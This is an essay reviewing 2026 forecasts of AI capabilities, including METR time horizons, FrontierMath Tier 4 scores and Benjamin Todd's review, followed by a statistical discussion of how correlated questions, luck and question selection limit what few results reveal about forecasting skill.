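Cotra's median for METR's 50% time horizon was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. For the 80th percentile, Cotra guessed that the true horizon would be about 40 hours, but expected that METR would be unable to measure one that long. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the median implied a doubling about every five months.

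The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised this a little because recent growth might have been faster. Traders had a similar view. On 1 February, prices on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* implied a median of about 20 hours, a 34% chance of more than 24 hours and only a 5% chance of more than 50 hours.

Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, called the January forecast "much too conservative". Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence that after ten more months of progress, AI agents were unlikely to fail half the time at 24-hour tasks, and guessed that the true horizon at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

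By November, recent models could finish tasks in METR's newer suite that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. That is above the January median and close to Cotra's 80th percentile, but well short of 100 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months, so the March guess may be too high. The comparison is approximate because METR has changed the tasks.

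Another Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, copies the AI 2026 survey's question about how fast the horizon doubles. Its prices in March implied a median of about 3.9 months, with an 18% chance of less than three months and a 5% chance of more than seven. The recent figure of 3.6 months is close to that median. Traders had seen the Opus 4.6 result by March, but the people who answered the survey in January had not.

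Cotra also named ten tasks in five areas, five of which AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year (about 80% each) and five of which it probably wouldn't (about 20% each). Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed them on 13 August:

- AI had clearly done two of the five likelier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel.
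- A coherent four-minute video seemed likely to follow by December. Cotra found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish.
- Of the harder five, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was close. AI had produced the mathematics, but people doubted that it could explain its results well enough.

Cotra judged that such milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. This is one person's assessment, made with help from two AI models, of loosely defined tasks. Cotra also points out that tasks tend to be easier for AI when they are easy to specify.

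### FrontierMath Tier 4

The largest forecast error of 2026 so far is on the hardest part of FrontierMath. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* (2025) gives the record on 21 December 2025 as 18.8%, or 9 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, or 18 of 48. One trader counted 20 problems that at least one model had solved.

Those results were already known on 9 May, when prices in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* implied a median forecast of about 68% for the best score by the end of the year. Traders gave a 12% chance to a score between 80% and 90%, and 4% to a score of 90% or more. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

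If the market resolves to the top band, the market's log score will be ln(0.04), or −3.2. A forecast that spread probability evenly across benchmark scores from 0% to 100% would have put 10% on that band and scored −2.3.

In June, five weeks after the traders made their forecasts, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 50 problems and removed another 7. If the old version had marked correct answers wrong on all 19, a perfect system could have scored only about 62% on it. Because the market can switch to an updated version of the test, traders had to guess both how good the models would become and whether Epoch AI would fix the errors.

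But the corrections can't explain the whole jump. The private part of the new version has 41 problems. If GPT-5.4 Pro had kept its 18 correct answers and all 12 corrections had turned a wrong answer into a right one, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. OpenAI's 97.6% is 40 out of 41, so at least ten more solved problems came from better models or luckier runs.

An accurate forecast of the capability index wouldn't have been enough to predict the Tier 4 score either. Cotra's median for Tier 4 was whatever score the index implied. If Tier 4 scores rise with the index as steeply as Tiers 1-3 scores did in the earlier example (0.14 logits per point), an increase in the index from 154 to 169 takes the record from 18.8% to about 65%, close to the market's median. Epoch AI's November value for GPT-6 Astra is 169, but the model solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems.

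Astra is unusually good at mathematics. Lee gives it 170 on a version of the index that uses only mathematics benchmarks, compared with 166 overall and 164 for software engineering. Using 170 instead of 166 would raise the predicted score to about 77%. The corrected problems and error in the conversion probably account for much of the remaining gap, but I can't separate their effects with so few figures.

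In May, traders had put the probability of a score of 80% or more at 16%, but it rose quickly after the new version was released. By 16 June, four days after the release, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put it at 98.9%. They had probably stopped forecasting by then, since a probability so close to 100% usually means that traders consider a question settled.

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (2026) that, after Astra's result, every problem in the tier had at least one AI solution and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The market is still open. Its rules exclude systems that cost more to run than paying people to solve the same problems, and they let the organisers adjust a score if a model has trained on the answers. Eli Lifland makes the final decision. The next best models in OpenAI's comparison,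 Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, scored 87.8%. If Lifland rejected Astra's score and no other model had passed 90% by the deadline, the answer would fall in the band below.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts from several groups with what had happened by October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who took "six months" from these leaders to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

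Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and predicted then that the record score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The record was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Most of the panel had predicted even lower scores than Todd.

Epoch AI's corrections to the problems don't explain this miss, because GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1-3 before they were made. A better forecast was possible, since by January 2025 the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had predicted 40% for the end of that year, which is higher than Todd's figure for a year later.

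Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, were also too low. The panel's experts, surveyed in November and December 2025, gave median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, matching the experts' 2030 forecast about five years early. Todd, who had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%. The two figures may differ because the site keeps changing its problems, but both are well above the forecasts for 2026.

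Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly 5 to 9. In spring 2026, the panel's medians were still 3 to 3.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In October, Todd considered the 6-hour forecast on track.

By Todd's count, three of five formal forecasts fell within their stated intervals. The two that missed were the forecasts of benchmark scores, and both were much too low. The other three were about the time horizon, AI companies' revenue and the share of work tasks that AI assists, and not all of those have final answers.

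Todd gives two reasons why the benchmark forecasts were low. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Todd had also wrongly treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% is the better comparison. In logits, the gain is 0.71 from 2% to 4%, 0.81 from 10% to 20%, and only 0.20 from 10% to 12%.

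Forecasters can easily avoid the second mistake by working in logits from the start. The first is harder to avoid because averaging two trends is a sensible response to uncertainty. Mixing two distributions instead, one for each trend, would have left more probability on the high scores.

Todd concluded that almost everyone's forecasts were too low, but the survey, the Metaculus crowd and *AI 2027* all overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified. The conclusion fits mathematics best. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because Todd believed that results on FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers,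 would be weak evidence of a model's ability to find new ideas.

### What stays open until 31 December

All of the forecasts in this table are for the end of 2026, and the latest figures are from December or earlier.

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra) | 174 |
| METR 50% time horizon | 24 hours (Cotra) | about a working week |
| METR doubling time | 3.9 months (Manifold) | 3.6 months |
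| METR 80% time horizon | 6 hours (Todd) | at least 3.1 hours |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 | 32% (Todd) | 94% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 68% (Manifold) | 97.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% (experts, Forecasting Research Institute) | at least 33% |

The misses on the two FrontierMath questions and LiveCodeBench Pro can only grow in December, unless someone disqualifies a score. The doubling time can move in either direction as METR adds models to the fit, and the capability index can fall if Epoch AI re-estimates it with new benchmarks.

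Forecasts of mathematical ability in 2027 will need another test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen from a collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the four other systems tested solved none.

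## How much can a handful of results say about forecasting skill?

The AI 2025 survey had five resolved questions about benchmark scores, and Todd graded five formal forecasts. Samples this small would be weak evidence of skill even if the questions were independent, and they aren't, because one good model can set records on many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the example of Gemini 3, which Google released with a table showing it ahead on nineteen benchmarks. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as the leader on nearly all the benchmarks in its tests. OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported scores on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so a forecaster who hadn't allowed for such a model was wrong about both for the same reason.

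### Counting related questions

Suppose the errors on n questions all have the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then:

variance = (σ² / n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent questions it would be σ²/n. The related questions are therefore worth fewer independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each question counts in full if r is 0, and all the questions together count as one if r is 1. Five questions with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.7.

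| Number of questions | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. With r = 0.5, asking about a hundred benchmarks in the same year gives little more evidence about average error than asking about five.

The right value of r for benchmark forecasts is uncertain, but correlations between models' scores offer a rough guide. Raw correlations partly reflect the passage of time, so Krakauer compared each model's score with the score expected for its release date. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, these differences still had an average correlation of 0.71, which would make five questions count as about 1.3 independent ones. For four models released after September 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was only 0.43, but four models is a very small sample.

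Forecast errors also have causes that model scores don't share, such as a corrected answer key on one benchmark, and these lower r. The correlation could also change over time. Epoch AI contrasts two possibilities: one underlying ability drives all the scores, or developers work separately on many skills because customers want them all. In the second case, r depends on which skills companies choose to pay for, and would fall if they specialised.

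The survey's median forecast was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld, so the errors weren't identical. But each year provides only one observation of any error common to all five benchmarks, and one year of results can't show how large such errors usually are.

The effective sample size also depends on the measure. If errors follow bell curves with a correlation of r = 0.5 between questions, hits and misses on the 80% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.16. Five questions are then equivalent to about three independent ones for measuring coverage, compared with 1.7 for measuring average error.

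Correlation between questions can make a set of results much weaker evidence about forecasting skill. In Open Philanthropy's review of the 2019 Metaculus questions, 15 of 32 benchmark results fell in the fastest quarter of the forecast distribution. If the results were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would have at least 15 land in that quarter about 0.6% of the time. If landing there had a correlation of 0.2 between any two questions, the 32 questions would be equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and the probability would be roughly 14%.

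### How Metaculus weights related questions

Tournament organisers can't wait for a good estimate of r, so Metaculus proposed a simpler method in 2024. An independent question gets a weight of 1, and a related one gets less. One example is a set of questions on which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. Many of the questions would resolve yes if the virus spread, and most would resolve no if it stayed contained, so the set counts for more than one independent question but far fewer than 15.

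For a group of N logically related questions, such as "above 1?" and "above 2?", each question gets this weight:

weight = log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1)

The last column below gives the correlation that would produce the same total under the formula for effective sample size.

| Questions in the group | Weight of each | Total weight | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.1 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
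| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.16 |

The weights suit large groups only if members of large groups are less closely related than members of small ones. That is plausible for 64 basketball teams but doubtful for 64 benchmarks that all depend on the same few models. Metaculus offers the formula as a reasonable choice, says people may disagree about how related two questions are, and acknowledges that its method doesn't capture every correlation.

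The weights visibly changed the 2024 bot leaderboard. One bot that had done very badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms moved from 13th place to 6th when the three were counted as 1.5 questions. Another bot, which had answered more than 100 questions, fell from 18th to 36th. Metaculus also calculates margins of error using the total weight instead of the number of questions, which makes them wider. Under its current tournament rules, Metaculus multiplies each Peer score by the question's weight, and typically changes the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others.

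### 149 intervals and one outcome

On RE-Bench, 149 respondents forecast a single outcome, a score of 1.13, and 87% of their 80% intervals contained it. With only one outcome, that share doesn't establish that the respondents were slightly too cautious. The usual margin of error, about five points, would support that conclusion, but its formula assumes 149 separate outcomes.

Suppose that all 149 people were perfectly calibrated and had the same information, so that they all gave the same 80% interval. On four questions out of five, all of their intervals would contain the outcome, and on the fifth, none would, so the share on a single question would never be near 80%. Badly calibrated people who disagreed could easily reach 80% on one question if the outcome fell where most of their intervals overlapped. The 87% therefore reflects how opinion was spread around 1.13, and is almost no evidence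 about calibration.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups of respondents. Epoch AI tested whether people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had forecast the benchmarks better or worse than everyone else, and found no significant difference (p = 0.39). Even a tiny p-value would have shown only that one group's views suited those five results better, and the other group might have scored better with a different set of model releases.

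Todd's three out of five is compatible with both good and poor calibration. A forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated has a 26% chance of capturing three or fewer of five independent outcomes. A forecaster whose "80%" intervals capture only half of outcomes in the long run still has a 19% chance of capturing at least four. Measuring a forecaster's coverage to within ten percentage points takes about 60 independent outcomes.

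### Intervals that can't all be right

Overconfidence can be easier to prove than calibration, sometimes before anyone knows the outcome. Ann and Ben, the invented forecasters from earlier, gave 80% intervals that didn't overlap. At most one of those intervals can contain the result, so their combined coverage can't exceed 50%.

In late 2024, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of them with a 90% interval. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. According to Carlini (2025), no possible answer for 2027 was inside more than half of the intervals, so at least half of the respondents must be wrong, although any of them could have entered 0 to 100. Some set their upper limit below 50%, a level that Carlini thinks existing models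 had probably already passed. For the value of the leading AI companies, a few people gave a 90% interval of $300 billion to $500 billion, while another gave $2 billion to $20 trillion.

Any organiser can run this check by counting, for each possible outcome, the share of intervals that contain it. The highest share is the best coverage the group can achieve on that question. A highest share of 50% on one question doesn't rule out 90% coverage overall, because other questions could make up for it. But if the highest share is below 90% on every question, the group's average coverage must also be below 90%. Carlini reports overconfidence across all the questions.

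The check can't identify which people are overconfident, and passing it proves little. If everyone gives nearly the same narrow interval, the peak is close to 100%, but every interval can still miss the actual score. In the AI 2025 survey, 87% of the intervals for SWE-bench Verified contained the actual score, so the peak was at least 87%, above the 80% target.

### How far luck can carry a forecaster

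A contest with few questions is also a poor way to find the best forecasters. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 only 78% of the time. If that advantage shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, as sampling theory suggests, the better forecaster would win about 57% of contests with five independent questions. If the five questions are so correlated that they count as only 1.7 independent ones, the figure falls to about 54%.

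Large fields make this worse. In one of Aldous's simulations, with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, the winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy. The best contestants made nearly identical forecasts and got nearly identical scores, while some of the many weaker ones scored higher because they happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes. When even the best contestants made sizeable errors, the top of the field won more often, but still less often than one might expect.

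The AI 2025 survey had 421 respondents and ten questions that resolved. If coin tosses decided who beat the median respondent on each of the five benchmarks, about 13 people would beat it on all five. Lucky streaks are more common when outcomes are correlated. In a year of fast progress, the same optimists will do well on most of the benchmarks, whatever their reasons for optimism. Aldous's model assumes independent errors, so it leaves this out, but he expects real contestants to err in the same direction when they rely on the same evidence.

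Even a hundred questions may be too few to compare forecasters' skill. Metaculus found that its professionals did better than its bots on 64% of the 99 questions they shared in spring 2026, but the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. The scores varied so much that it would take about 800 independent questions to detect the average gap of 1.25 points. Metaculus also notes that the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout its first four tournaments, even though their measured scores rose and fell.

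### Who chooses the questions

People usually write forecasting questions about benchmarks that are hard at the time. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which the top models score poorly attract more attention. Choosing hard benchmarks favours large later rises, because a record score of 25% can rise by 75 points, while one of 95% can rise by only five. Scores may still rise little, since a hard benchmark may stay hard for years.

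The choice of questions also affects how skilled forecasters look. A forecast of no change was easy to beat in the AI 2025 survey, where all the benchmarks had plenty of room to rise, but hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, where many quantities moved slowly. A margin over that forecast is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the questions were chosen.

Selection can also produce errors in the opposite direction. People may write forecasting questions about a benchmark because its record has just jumped. If the jump was partly luck, the next gain will tend to be smaller, and people who extrapolate from the jump will forecast too high, as many did on FrontierMath after o3.

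Whoever writes a scorecard chooses which forecasts to grade, and *AI 2027* can look too fast or too slow depending on that choice. AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90%. But Todd also points out that the scenario gave the largest AI company annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario would look too slow on a scorecard limited to revenue and too fast on one limited to SWE-bench Verified.

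Todd is unusually open about personal mistakes. But forecasters choose whether to publish a review, and those with embarrassing records have less reason to. Published reviews may therefore make forecasters look better than they are, even if each review is honest.

### A fairer test

A better test would choose its benchmarks by a rule anyone can apply. For example, it could include every benchmark in a named public collection that has at least four dated records and a current score between 10% and 80%. This would bring in dull and neglected benchmarks along with the famous ones. The organiser would reapply the rule at the start of each period to replace saturated benchmarks.

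Everyone would forecast on the same day, at lead times of three, six and twelve months. The organiser would add two automatic forecasts, one that predicts no change and one that extends the past trend in logits, each with a spread based on its own past errors. The main result would be the difference between the human and automatic scores on each question. An unexpected release often worsens both scores, so taking the difference cancels part of the shared error.

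The organiser would then average these differences within each period and treat each period as a single observation. If r is 0.5 within a period and separate periods are independent, 240 benchmarks in one period count as about two independent questions, while ten benchmarks in each of eight periods count as about 14.5, so adding periods is far more useful than adding benchmarks. But periods may also be related. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. This uncertainty affected forecasts for more than one year, and a wrong answer could have made the forecasts worse for several periods in a row.

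With so few observations, the margin of error depends heavily on how it is calculated. For a bot with five weighted questions, Metaculus got a 95% interval from −4 to 10 by resampling the scores, and one from −115 to 130 with a t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five scores. Metaculus chose the t-test, and it also recommends fixing the scoring method before collecting any data.

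To avoid rewarding luck, the organiser should pick the best forecasters on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus selects its bot team this way, using only questions that the professionals didn't answer. For benchmark forecasts, the second set should come from a later period, because a single model release could otherwise raise the same forecasters' scores on both sets. Eight periods that don't overlap take two years for forecasts made three months ahead, and eight years for forecasts made twelve months ahead.
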